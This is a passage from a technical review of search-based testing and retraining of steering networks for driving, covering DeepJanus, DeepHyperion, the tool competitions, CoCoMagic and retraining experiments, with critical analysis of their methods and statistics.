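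comma.ai also tried warping recorded images to show the view from a different position, as NVIDIA had done. The distortions grew with the distance from the original position, and the network learned to use them as a clue to the correct steering. DAVE-2's training carried the same risk. A network trained this way might respond to the marks that an image filter leaves behind, even if it could still see the road well.

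World models have their own errors. When the researchers used theirs to move the car half a metre sideways, the generated images showed a smaller move. In a closed-loop test, the images would then show the car closer to the centre than it was, and the network might steer back too little.

More companies now train in closed loop. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a driving network that was trained further by trial and error inside a world model. The network had fewer collisions and completed more scenarios than a leading end-to-end network. Those tests were also simulated and did not use altered images, so they can't show how the network would respond to a dirty lens.

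Only some results from the older networks carry over to newer ones. Offline scores are weak because steering changes the next camera image. Every driving system has this feedback, and the weakness also appeared in the path planner and the laser-based system. Closed-loop training should make steady drift less common, but an altered image can still make the network worse at correcting the car's position. The rankings of which image filters do the most harm are much less likely to carry over, since they already differ between simulators and between networks of the same period.

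The thresholds need replacing too. A limit of 2.5 degrees does not directly apply to a system that outputs a curvature or a path, but a limit on drift in metres works for all of these systems. At 30 km/h, a steady curvature error of 0.004 per metre moves the car a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds, whatever its steering ratio. The library by Leonhard and colleagues could supply both halves of such a test, because it applies the same filters to stored images and to simulated drives.

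Researchers have begun to run closed-loop tests with altered images on larger systems, such as InterFuser in generated scenery and the multi-camera planner UniAD in simulated rain. Vision-language-action models, which combine camera images with text and output a driving action, differ more from the networks in these experiments. They might recognise a dirty lens and slow down, so a test of such a model should score its speed as well as its path, and count a safe stop separately from a failure to finish.

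## Searching a simulator for the roads where lane keeping starts to fail

In a closed-loop test, a tester can change the shape of the road until the car starts to leave its lane, without altering images, the camera or the weather. Riccio and Tonella (2020) built a tool for this called DeepJanus, described in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*. DeepJanus searches for pairs of nearly identical roads, called frontier pairs, where the car drives one road correctly and leaves its lane on the other.

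### Describing a road with a few numbers

Every DeepJanus road has two lanes and crosses flat grass on a clear day, so the roads differ only in shape. Ten control points define each road's shape. The first is fixed, and the software places each of the others 25 metres from the one before, in a random direction. It then joins them with a Catmull-Rom spline, a smooth curve that passes through every control point.

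The curve between two neighbouring points depends on only four points: the two at its ends, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the next one on either side, $p_0$ and $p_3$. In the simplest version of the spline, the curve's midpoint is

$$\frac{-p_0+9p_1+9p_2-p_3}{16}$$

If a control point moves 4 metres sideways, the midpoints of the two adjoining stretches move 2.25 metres in the same direction. The midpoints of the next stretch on each side move 0.25 metres the other way, and the road beyond those stretches doesn't change. A search can therefore reshape one bend without disturbing the others.

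*Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) describes a road by curvature values instead, and notes that another tool used only five. This leaves fewer unknowns, but changing an early bend rotates the rest of the road, so the road can more easily cross itself.

DeepJanus accepts a road if its start and end differ, it fits inside a fixed square and it does not cross itself. These rules put no limit on how sharply the road may bend. After each simulated drive, the tool scores the car's worst moment:

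$$eval=\min_t\left(\frac{w}{2}-d_t\right)$$

Here $w$ is the width of the lane and $d_t$ is the distance from the lane centre to the car's centre of mass at time $t$. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays at most 1.4 metres scores 0.6, and one that strays 2.3 metres scores −0.3 and fails. A car that scores 0.1 also passes, but the search uses the low score as a sign that it is close to a failure.

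### How DeepJanus finds frontier pairs

DeepJanus searches over pairs of roads and gives each pair $x$, with roads $m_1$ and $m_2$, two scores. It tries to make the first as large as possible and the second as small as possible:

$$f_1(x)=spars(x,A)-k\,dist(m_1,m_2)$$

$$f_2(x)=\begin{cases}eval(m_1)\cdot eval(m_2)&\text{if this is positive}\\-1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In $f_1$, $A$ is the archive of frontier pairs found so far, and $spars$ is the distance from the new pair to the nearest pair in $A$. The tool measures the distance between two roads by the edits needed to turn one sequence of points and angles into the other. A high $f_1$ means that a pair differs from those already in the archive while its own two roads are alike.

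The search uses the other score, $f_2$, to move the pair towards the point of failure. It multiplies the two roads' scores, so 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.20, and 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.02. If one road scores 0.1 and the other −0.1, the product is negative and $f_2$ becomes −1.

The search works as follows:

1. Generate 12 valid roads that the car can drive without leaving its lane.
2. Copy each road and move a control point in one of the copies, which makes a pair.
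3. Drive the roads in the simulator and calculate both scores.
4. Compare each frontier pair with its nearest neighbour in the archive. If the distance is more than 35, add the new pair. Otherwise, keep whichever of the two pairs has the more similar roads.
5. Select parents with NSGA-II, a standard method for searches with several goals. It prefers pairs that no other pair beats on both scores.
6. Mutate each selected pair by moving a control point in one of its roads, and try again if the new road is invalid.
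7. Replace up to two of the weakest pairs with new ones made from the original roads, starting with roads that have not yet led to a frontier pair. This repopulation helps a search that has got stuck.
8. Return to step 3, for 100 rounds in all.

For roads, Riccio and Tonella set $k$ to 0.01, so the similarity of the two roads barely affects $f_1$. With a $spars$ of 40, a pair of roads 10 apart scores 39.9 and a pair 2 apart scores 39.98. Step 4 must therefore provide most of the pressure to keep the roads alike, and it applies only to pairs that have already reached the frontier.

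### A good driver and a poor one

To compare two drivers, Riccio and Tonella measure how far each one's frontier lies from an easy road. For a set of roads $S$ and a straight road $\Omega$, the frontier radius is

$$radius(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{m\in S}dist(m,\Omega)$$

The inner radius uses the roads on which the car passed the test, and the outer radius uses those on which it failed. A larger radius means a road has to differ more from a straight one before the car fails.

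The researchers trained two versions of DAVE-2 on drives by the BeamNG simulator's autopilot at up to 15 miles an hour. The good model was trained on 30 varied roads and the poor one on a single wavy road. They then ran DeepJanus ten times on each model.

| | Good driver | Poor driver |
|---|---|---|
| Failed roads on the frontier | 142 | 229 |
| Failed roads that meet the bend guideline | 1 | 56 |
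| Inner radius | 55.97 | 52.85 |
| Outer radius | 57.24 | 55.57 |

The guideline, from the American association of state highway officials, recommends a bend radius of at least 47 feet (14.3 metres) at 15 miles an hour. The good driver failed on only one road that met the guideline, where the bend radius was 11 centimetres above the minimum.

The share of failures within the guideline separates the drivers much better than the frontier radius does. The good driver's inner radius is 6 per cent larger, which is statistically significant. Its outer radius is only 3 per cent larger, which is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.093), although Riccio and Tonella describe it as significant. Because the radius is an average distance, it can also hide a serious fault, since a driver that fails on one nearly straight road and many twisty ones may still have a large radius.

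The poor driver probably lacked practice on varied roads rather than on sharp bends. The wavy road in its training followed $y=10\sin(x/10)$, in metres, which has a bend radius of 10 metres at each crest. That is tighter than the guideline allows, yet the driver failed on 56 roads with gentler bends.

DeepJanus could make bends sharper than the guideline allows, and most of the good driver's failures came from such roads. A search confined to bends with a radius of at least 47 feet might have found more failures on roads that meet the guideline, so the result doesn't mean that the driver is safe on nearly all of them.

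Riccio and Tonella also compared DeepJanus with DLFuzz, but only on classifiers of handwritten digits, because DLFuzz changes single images and cannot change a drive. DeepJanus produced a larger outer radius for the good classifier (10.60) than for the poor one (10.33). With DLFuzz, the radii were 9.89 for the good classifier and 9.98 for the poor one, which was not a significant difference. The DeepJanus radii were also larger overall, which Riccio and Tonella count as more thorough exploration. But DLFuzz is designed to keep its changes small, while DeepJanus is designed to favor unusual inputs, so some of that gap reflects their different goals.

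### Mapping failures by the kind of road

An engineer can't see from a list of frontier pairs what the failing roads have in common. In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) arranged the tests on a map whose axes are interpretable features, such as the number of turns and the radius of the sharpest bend. Each cell holds the road with the worst score for that combination of feature values.

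DeepHyperion starts with 24 varied roads. It repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, alters that cell's road and drives the result. The new road goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the road already there has a better driving score than the new one. Because the choice of cell is random, the search doesn't keep returning to the worst failure.

To choose the features, four of the researchers labelled 440 roads by eye and looked for measurements that matched their labels. They also used two features of the drive itself: how much the steering angle varied, and the car's average distance from the lane centre.

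In ten-hour runs on a DAVE-2 driver in BeamNG, DeepHyperion found an average of 140 to 213 failures, depending on the pair of features, while DeepJanus found 5.2. This comparison probably overstates DeepHyperion's advantage, because the DeepJanus figure seems to count only its archive, which leaves out similar failures by design. Counting filled cells in the feature grid is fairer, because many failures of the same kind count once. With the two driving features as axes, DeepHyperion's failures filled 53.4 cells and DeepJanus's filled about 5.

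Zohdinasab and colleagues also looked for regions of their maps where most of the roads had caused failures. They found clear ones on maps that paired the car's average distance from the lane centre with either steering variation or the sharpest bend. They found none on the map that paired number of turns with sharpest bend, the only one made from road features alone. They suggest that driving features may be better for explaining failures, but this is partly circular, since a car that leaves its lane has by definition been far from the centre. An engineer who wants to know in advance which roads are dangerous still needs road features.

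### What the competitions found

Since 2021, workshops on software testing have run competitions for tools that generate difficult roads. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest between six tools, and *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) describes one between three. Both contests used two drivers in BeamNG: a DAVE-2 network, and BeamNG.AI, a rule-based driver that knows the shape of the whole road in advance. The rules excluded roads that turned too sharply, crossed themselves or left a 200-metre square.

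Each tool had three hours per run. The table gives the 2024 averages over six runs. The diversity score ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how widely a tool's failures spread over a feature map and over groups of similar failures.

| Tool | Driver | Tests | Failures | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | DAVE-2 | 204 | 16.8 | 0.54 |
| AmbieGenVAE | DAVE-2 | 232 | 2.3 | 0.18 |
| OptAngle | DAVE-2 | 243 | 3.0 | 0.07 |
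| CRAG | BeamNG.AI | 312 | 41.2 | 0.29 |
| AmbieGenVAE | BeamNG.AI | 343 | 48.8 | 0.30 |
| OptAngle | BeamNG.AI | 366 | 167.2 | 0.20 |

CRAG won both years. It works through combinations of broad road settings, then samples a specific road for each combination. OptAngle made BeamNG.AI fail about four times as often as CRAG did, but the failures OptAngle caused were more alike.

The results can't show that the network is the better driver, because the test conditions differed. DAVE-2 had a speed limit of 25 km/h, while BeamNG.AI had a limit of 70 km/h. DAVE-2 failed if more than 10 per cent of the car was outside the lane, but BeamNG.AI was allowed 85 per cent. Neither report gives results for a random road generator, so they also don't show how much the searches improved on random generation.

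The contests have since moved from generating roads to making better use of existing ones. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which five tools had to select which existing tests to run. *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which four tools had to order tests so that failures came early. The tests came from a collection of 32,580 recorded drives, so the organisers already knew which had failed.

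The main score was the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For $n$ tests, of which $m$ fail at positions $TF_i$ in the order,

$$APFD=1-\frac{\sum_i TF_i}{nm}+\frac{1}{2n}$$

If the failures among ten tests come first and fourth, the score is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80. Random order averages 0.50.

| Tool | Mean APFD | Simulated time to first failure | Orders returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadFury | 0.80 | 52 s | 100% |
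| EagleSemble | 0.78 | 46 s | 14.5% |
| RTE4SDC | 0.77 | 48 s | 100% |
| KSERESNET | 0.62 | 78 s | 100% |
| Random order | 0.50 | 146 s | Not given |

If $m$ of $n$ tests fail, a perfect order scores $1-m/2n$, which is 0.80 when 40 per cent fail. Aryan and colleagues don't give the share that failed, so RoadFury's 0.80 could be close to the best possible score or well short of it. EagleSemble's averages cover only the one in seven test suites for which it returned an order. Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues (2026) report in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* that the only entrant in a sister contest had the same problem, failing on 86 per cent of suites.

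RoadFury took less than half a second to rank a set of tests. A good ranking could therefore save an engineer hours of simulation after each update to a driving model, but only if earlier drives help predict how the new version will fail.

### Searching for differences between two versions

An update to a driving system can introduce new faults. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues built CoCoMagic to look for such faults (*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, 2025). They tested it in the CARLA simulator by comparing the original InterFuser with a version they had retrained on additional data.

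CoCoMagic keeps the car's route fixed and uses cooperative co-evolution to evolve two populations. One consists of traffic scenes, with their weather, vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles. The other consists of changes to a scene, such as adding a pedestrian or turning sunshine into rain. The software combines scenes with changes and scores each combination. The fitness of a scene or a change is the score of the best combination that includes it.

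The main experiment used five metamorphic relations that all expect the car to slow down: when a pedestrian appears at the roadside, when a pedestrian or a vehicle appears ahead, when night falls and when it starts to rain. If $E$ measures how badly a version violates the relation, the score for a scene $s$ and a change $q$ is

$$Diff(s,q)=\big|\max(E_{new},0)-\max(E_{old},0)\big|$$

In one test, CoCoMagic added rain and a pedestrian on a crossing. The original InterFuser stopped, but the retrained version drove close past the pedestrian, with a violation of 1.14. If the original had scored 1.10, the difference would have been only 0.04, so the search misses faults that both versions share. It also scores an improvement the same as an equally large deterioration, so an engineer still has to check which version did worse.

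Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared CoCoMagic with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves each scene and its changes as one unit. They ran each method ten times, with 500 simulations per run.

| Method | Average difference found | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoMagic | 1.55 | 7.4 hours |
| Genetic algorithm | 1.01 | 9.0 hours |
| Random search | 1.11 | 8.9 hours |

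CoCoMagic also found distinct differences faster. But when the researchers counted only tests that were very unlike one another, the ordinary genetic algorithm found more, except among the most severe differences. The genetic algorithm had a lower average than random search, so evolution alone doesn't explain CoCoMagic's advantage, which probably comes from splitting the problem into two populations.

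The researchers also tried to keep the tests realistic, in the sense of similar to earlier drives in CARLA rather than to real traffic. They penalised scenes that were far from about 800 scenes recorded on those drives and, in some runs, started the search from the recordings. Doing both brought the tests 47 per cent closer to the recorded scenes but reduced the number of distinct differences by 34 per cent and their average size by 35 per cent.

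### Unstable results and unlikely roads

All these searches are slow. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* reports 30 to 40 seconds for one BeamNG test, and a CoCoMagic test takes about two minutes. A DeepJanus run alters 12 roads in each of 100 rounds, which requires at least 1,200 drives, or 10 to 13 hours at the BeamNG rate. An engineer could not spend that long testing every small update.

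Simulators can also give different results for the same test, which is a particular problem at the frontier. Suppose the two roads in a pair have average scores of 5 and −5 centimetres, and each road's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. Each road then gets the wrong verdict in 16 per cent of runs, and running each road once gives the right verdict for both only 71 per cent of the time. Noise can also make two roads that the car would usually pass look like a frontier pair. Riccio and Tonella repeated the whole search ten times but do not report repeating the drives on each pair.

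Yousefizadeh and colleagues ran a test twice more if its first violation exceeded 0.2, and took the median of the three results. This removes many false alarms, but it misses any fault that, by chance, didn't show in the first run. For a frontier pair, a tester could drive both roads ten times and report how often the car failed on each.

The frontier's position also depends on the simulator's tyres and camera images, and on how the tester defines failure. DeepJanus counts a failure when the car's centre of mass leaves the lane, while the study of test generators allows up to 95 per cent of the car to be outside. The BeamNG experiments did not repeat their failing roads in another simulator, which would be an easy first check before trying any of them with a physical car.

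Some of the failing roads outside the highway guideline could still exist. Those on which the good driver failed had an average minimum radius of 37.4 feet (11.4 metres). Taking such a bend at 15 miles an hour requires a sideways acceleration of about 0.4 g, roughly half of what ordinary tyres can provide on dry asphalt. A car could take the bend, and drivers meet bends that tight in car parks and on mountain hairpins. Testers can ignore these failures in a lane-keeping system for motorways, but perhaps not in one for city streets.

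A road that meets the guideline may still be rare. Placing control points at random angles every 25 metres produces far more twists than most real roads have, and the search then favours the hardest of them. So, as with randomly drawn weather, a tester can't convert CRAG's 16.8 failures in 204 tests into a failure rate for ordinary driving.

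## Retraining steering networks on the failures found

Engineers usually repair a steering network by training it further with inputs on which it failed. They give each of these inputs a correct steering angle, mix them with the original training data and resume training. They include the original data because a network trained only on foggy images may get worse in sunshine. They then test the new network on inputs kept out of the training.

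Studies that retrain a steering network on the failures found usually report an improvement, but its cause is harder to establish because the network also trains for longer, often on better-labelled data from new roads.

### Where the correct angles come from

Retraining requires the correct steering angle for each image, but a testing tool can flag an angle as wrong without it. The simplest source is the label of the seed image. Tian and colleagues reused the original labels for their images with added rain and fog, because they assumed that the driver's angle still applied. That label is wrong if the alteration changes the correct steering, as a large rotation or added snow can. An engineer can dismiss a false alarm caused by a wrong label during testing, but a network trained on that label learns to steer incorrectly.

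The completely white images that DeepTest's guided search can produce are an extreme case. Suppose one comes from a bend that needs 10 degrees to the left and another from a bend that needs 10 degrees to the right. The images are identical, so the network has to give the same answer for both, and 0 degrees gives the lowest mean squared error. Retraining on this pair would therefore teach the network to steer straight when it can't see the road.

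DeepXplore takes its labels from a majority vote among several networks. This works for classes, but steering angles rarely match exactly, so a tester would have to use the mean or the median. If three networks steer 12 degrees left, 3 right and 4 right, the median is 3 degrees right and the mean is 1.7 degrees left. If the road bends sharply to the left, both are wrong, and training on either would worsen the only network that steered correctly. Training on votes also makes the networks more alike, so a later round of differential testing would find fewer disagreements even if the errors remained.

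In a simulator, a conventional controller that knows the exact course of the road can supply the labels. Lambertenghi and colleagues used one in their benchmark of image filters. The network drove the car while the controller ran in "shadow mode", recording what it would have done from each position the car reached. Unlike labels from a drive along the lane centre, these remain usable after the car has drifted.

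Their controller steers by pure pursuit, which means that it aims for a point on the path some distance ahead. If the point is $d$ metres away and $y$ metres to one side of the car's heading, and the axles are $L$ metres apart, the wheel angle is

$$\delta=\arctan\frac{2Ly}{d^2}$$

If a car with 2.7 metres between its axles is 1 metre off course on a straight road, the controller steers 3.1 degrees when it aims at a point 10 metres ahead and 0.8 degrees when the point is 20 metres ahead. Both angles would bring the car back, so the controller's angle is only one of several acceptable answers.

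A more serious weakness is that the controller works from the map without using the image. When fog hides a bend, the label is still the exact angle for it, and the network can match that label only by memorising the road or using an accidental clue in the image. Lambertenghi's group reduced this problem by limiting the filters to strengths at which a person can still understand the scene.

### DeepTest's result on neighbouring frames

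Tian and colleagues retrained only Epoch. They added rain and fog to the frames of one Udacity drive and trained Epoch on its original data plus a random 66 per cent of the resulting images. They tested it on the remaining 34 per cent and on the unaltered versions of those images.

| Test images | Error before | Error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain added | 0.13 | 0.07 | 46% |
| Fog added | 0.18 | 0.10 | 44% |
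| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 46 per cent, comes from the row for rain.

The random split makes these figures hard to trust, because neighbouring frames of the drive are nearly identical. For a foggy test frame, the frames before and after it each had a 0.34 chance of not being in the training set with the same fog, so the chance that both were missing is 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12 per cent. The other 88 per cent of test frames had at least one almost identical training image with almost the same steering angle, so a network could do well on this test by memorising the drive.

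There is a hint in the figures that this happened. After retraining, Epoch's steering error was lower in rain (0.07) than on the same frames without rain (0.09), although rain can only hide parts of the road. Epoch had trained on rainy and foggy frames from this drive, but apparently not on the dry ones. Splitting the drive into long stretches, or testing on a different drive, would have prevented the overlap.

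The experiment also doesn't test retraining on failures, because the sample came from all the altered images. At DeepTest's main tolerance, Epoch had 135 violations in fog. Rambo had 4,112, so there were at least that many foggy images, and Epoch steered acceptably on at least about 97 per cent of them. Epoch's improvement therefore came mostly from ordinary training on images of altered weather.

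### Retraining tested by driving

Lambertenghi and colleagues had DAVE-2 drive two new roads in the Udacity simulator with their image filters on, at five strengths each, while the controller recorded the labels. They retrained the network with a single pass through this data, then tested it in closed loop on separate roads in the simulator's own weather and lighting, without filters. The last column assumes 14 test roads, the number that fits the percentages.

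| Conditions | Success before | Success after | Roads completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% | 78% | 9, then 11 |
| Fog | 14% | 57% | 2, then 8 |
| Rain | 42% | 78% | 6, then 11 |
| Snow | 35% | 78% | 5, then 11 |
| Moonlight | 21% | 78% | 3, then 11 |
| Starlight | 21% | 78% | 3, then 11 |
| Dawn | 57% | 64% | 8, then 9 |

The largest gain in the paper, from 5 to 85 per cent, is for an eighth condition, a dark overcast sky. The 5 is probably a misprint for 50, since the network failed on only seven roads.

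These results are much better evidence than DeepTest's. The roads were new, the car had to stay on them, and the weather came from the simulator instead of a filter. Rain is the fairest case because the filters included fog and snow but no rain. The network still completed five more roads in rain.

However, the network also completed two more roads in clear weather, where tolerance of fog or snow doesn't help. Unless those two roads were luck, part of the gain must have another cause. The new data came from extra roads and probably included many views from a car that the filters had pushed off course, each labelled with the steering needed to recover. Training on these recoveries could help the network in any weather.

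Comparing the results with those in clear weather roughly controls for this general improvement. Before retraining, the network completed nine roads in clear weather and two in fog, a gap of seven. After retraining, the gap was three. The gap between clear weather and rain fell from three roads to none. This suggests that the network became less sensitive to weather, although with so few roads, a couple of lucky drives could change the result.

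Lambertenghi's group does not report training a second copy of DAVE-2 on the same frames and labels without the filters. That comparison would have been a better check, and it would have needed no further driving because the testing library already logs both the filtered and the unfiltered images.

The retrained network also steered less smoothly. In clear weather its jitter, a measure of how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes, rose from 2.3 to 5.2 per cent. The researchers treat this as a drawback of retraining. Some of the increase may come from how they calculated the average, which covers only the roads that the car completed. After retraining, it included roads on which the car had previously failed, which were presumably harder.

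SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, showed a similar pattern. After one training pass through filtered images, its score rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain, but also from 0.66 to 0.72 in clear weather.

Baresi and colleagues retrained their steering networks for up to 50 more passes on the original data mixed with images whose scenery a diffusion model had changed. In the simulator's own conditions, failures fell by 35.2 per cent on average, and by 81.7 per cent in fog. The test conditions came from a different source than the training images, which is a strength. But they don't report how many failures remained, and the four networks had failed only 31 times in those conditions before retraining, so the percentages may rest on a few failures. They also didn't compare the retrained networks with copies trained for just as long on the original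 data alone.

### Choosing what to train on

A search can produce far more failing images than an engineer wants to add, and some are more useful than others. DeepXplore added 100 images to the 60,000 used to train three classifiers of handwritten digits, then trained them for five more passes. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 per cent more with 100 of DeepXplore's images than with 100 random or 100 adversarial ones. The comparison is fair because the sets were the same size, but it is only a rough guide for steering networks because DeepXplore did not repeat it on its driving models.

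Wang and colleagues designed RobOT to choose images by their effect on the training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. RobOT generates test images, retrains the network on them and measures its accuracy on a separate set of adversarial images. It repeats these steps until the accuracy reaches a target.

Its main score is the gap by which Wang's group judges how close a worst-case search is to finishing. For a seed image $x_0$, an altered image $x$, a limit $\epsilon$ on the change to each pixel and a gradient $g$ of the loss, the score is

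$$\epsilon\sum_p|g_p|-\sum_p(x_p-x_{0,p})\,g_p$$

RobOT trains on a mix of local worst cases, which score near zero, and milder failures, which training on the worst cases alone would leave out. One strategy takes half its images from each end of the range of scores, and another divides the range into equal sections and draws the same number of images from each.

Wang's group compared RobOT's strategies with DeepGini, which picks the images a classifier is least certain about. They used four datasets of small images, such as digits and items of clothing, and added the same number of images with each method. RobOT's strategies improved robustness by 30 to 85 per cent more on average, depending on which tool had generated the images. The group did not test random selection, so it is unclear how much of the benefit variety alone would have provided.

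In another experiment, two generators ran for 20 minutes each. ADAPT, which is guided by neuron coverage, produced 17,864 test images on average, and RobOT's generator produced 13,667. Retraining on ADAPT's images raised robustness by 34 percentage points, compared with 51 for RobOT's. The number of failures a tool finds is therefore a poor predictor of how much they will help in training.

The repairs also worked less well on images from other tools. Networks retrained on images from gradient attacks were 19 to 26 percentage points less accurate on images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT than on new images from the same attacks. On CIFAR-10, they correctly classified fewer than one in five of the images from those three tools.

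All of these networks were classifiers, and neither selection method carries over directly to steering. DeepGini needs class probabilities, which a steering network doesn't produce. RobOT's score uses the gradient of the loss. If the loss is the squared error $(f(x)-y)^2$, its gradient is $2(f(x)-y)\nabla f(x)$, which is zero when the angle is exactly right, so an image with no steering error would have the same score as a local worst case. A tester using RobOT would first have to discard every image on which the angle was acceptable.

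### Searching for training images with a simulator and a GAN

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) reports the most thorough retraining experiment, although its networks label pixels and do not steer. Its tool, DESIGNATE, varies the position and direction of a car in a simulated town. The simulator produces a map that marks each pixel as road, car, building and so on. A GAN turns the map into a realistic street image, and the map serves as the correct label for that image. A genetic search looks for images that the network labels badly and that differ from those already found.

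The researchers added as many as 900 images from each method to 2,975 real training photographs, retrained the network and tested it on 500 other real photographs. They repeated the experiment ten times, and also ran a version for pictures of Mars with a different simulator. The scores measure the overlap between the network's labels and the correct ones, for cars in the street scenes and for all terrain types on Mars.

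| Training | Median score, streets | Median score, Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 100 more passes, no new images | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Real photographs with altered weather | 0.84 | Not tested |
| Random scenes with the GAN | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| DESIGNATE's search without the GAN | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| DeepJanus's search without the GAN | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| DeepJanus's search with the GAN | 0.86 | 0.50 |
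| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.53 |

DESIGNATE's gain on street scenes was 0.08. Longer training alone gave 0.02 and random scenes gave 0.03, so the search accounts for about 0.05, more than half of the gain. DESIGNATE used fewer images, since its searches found only 721 on average.

Attaoui and colleagues conclude that simulator images are less effective for retraining than realistic ones. The results from their search method support this, but DeepJanus did slightly better on street scenes without the GAN than with it. The choice of scenes may matter as much as their realism.

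They also conclude that changing only the weather is less effective, since it did no better than longer training. The experiment can't show this for bad weather, because the test photographs were ordinary street scenes. Some of the weather images, made by a GAN from another tool called TACTIC, were also faulty, with labels marking cars in rainy and snowy daytime scenes where no cars were visible.

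DESIGNATE's GAN can omit cars in the same way. The tool therefore compares the network's score on the simulator's picture with its score on the GAN's version, and rejects the image if the score on the GAN's version is much worse. This removes pictures with missing cars, but it may also remove genuine failures, because a car that is visible but hard to recognise in the realistic version causes the same drop in score.

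### Training on what the network is sensitive to

An engineer can also choose which kinds of alteration to train on, instead of choosing individual images. A sensitivity-based method measures how much each filter raises the steering error at each strength, then trains mainly on the settings that raise it most. If the average error is 2 degrees on clear images, 3 with blur and 8 with fog, the next round of training would use mostly foggy images. The engineer would then measure again, because blur might now cause the larger error. Measuring the error requires only the network's outputs and the correct angles. The engineer also needs to limit the strength of each filter, or the method will favour images in which nobody could see the road.

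Shen, Zheng and colleagues developed an approach of this type for steering in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-Based Steering*. *AutoJoin* (2022), which cites their work, describes a method that trains steering together with a denoising autoencoder, a network that rebuilds the clean image from an altered copy. The clean image is the target for the rebuilding, so that part of the training does not depend on steering labels.

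Counting failures by type can narrow the choice further. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes closed-loop retraining of openpilot, which could keep its lane but not turn at junctions. Before retraining, sideways errors caused 2.5 to 3.8 times as many failures as collisions with the vehicle ahead did. The new training therefore covered only the car's sideways path and left its speed to the existing software.

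### Controls that separate the causes

*LaWanle* (2026) shows that comparing a model before and after retraining can be misleading. In its tests of driving models on turns in simulators reconstructed from real drives, two retrained models passed 8 and 9 percentage points more turns than the models they started from. But most of that gain also appeared in a model trained for just as long without new data, and neither retrained model passed measurably more turns than that model on any benchmark. Retraining can still work, since the same project taught a lane-keeping model to turn by adjusting 5 per cent of its parameters, and the improvement carried over to two other benchmarks.

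The next table shows which retraining studies included each of four important controls. "Equal data" means that the study compared the network trained on the failures with one trained on about as many other new images.

| Study | Task | Equal data | Random images | New conditions in the test | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Steering | No | No | No | No |
| DeepXplore | Digits | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not applicable |
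| Lambertenghi and colleagues | Steering and speed | No | No | Yes, though related to the filters | Yes |
| Baresi and colleagues | Steering | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Image classes | Yes | No | Yes, from other tools | Not applicable |
| Attaoui and colleagues | Pixel labels | Yes | Yes | Yes, real photographs | No |

The experiments with the best controls did not involve steering. The steering experiments show that retrained networks can drive better in simulated bad weather, but they did not compare training sets of equal size, so they do not show that failures found by a testing tool are better training material than the same number of randomly altered images.

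One experiment could settle this for a given steering network. The engineer would start from identical copies and train each for the same number of steps:

- **Copy A** trains on the old data only.
- **Copy B** also trains on unaltered images from new roads.
- **Copy C** trains on the same new images with random alterations.
- **Copy D** trains on an equal number of failures that the tool found on those roads.

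The same controller would label all the new images. Comparing A with the original network would show the effect of longer training, comparing B with A the effect of new roads, comparing C with B the effect of altered images, and comparing D with C the effect of the search. Each copy would then drive unfamiliar roads in closed loop, both in clear weather and with alterations that none of the copies had trained on. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

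The engineer would also need to run the testing tool again on copy D, because the old failures are now in its training data and the search that found them was adapted to a network that has since changed.
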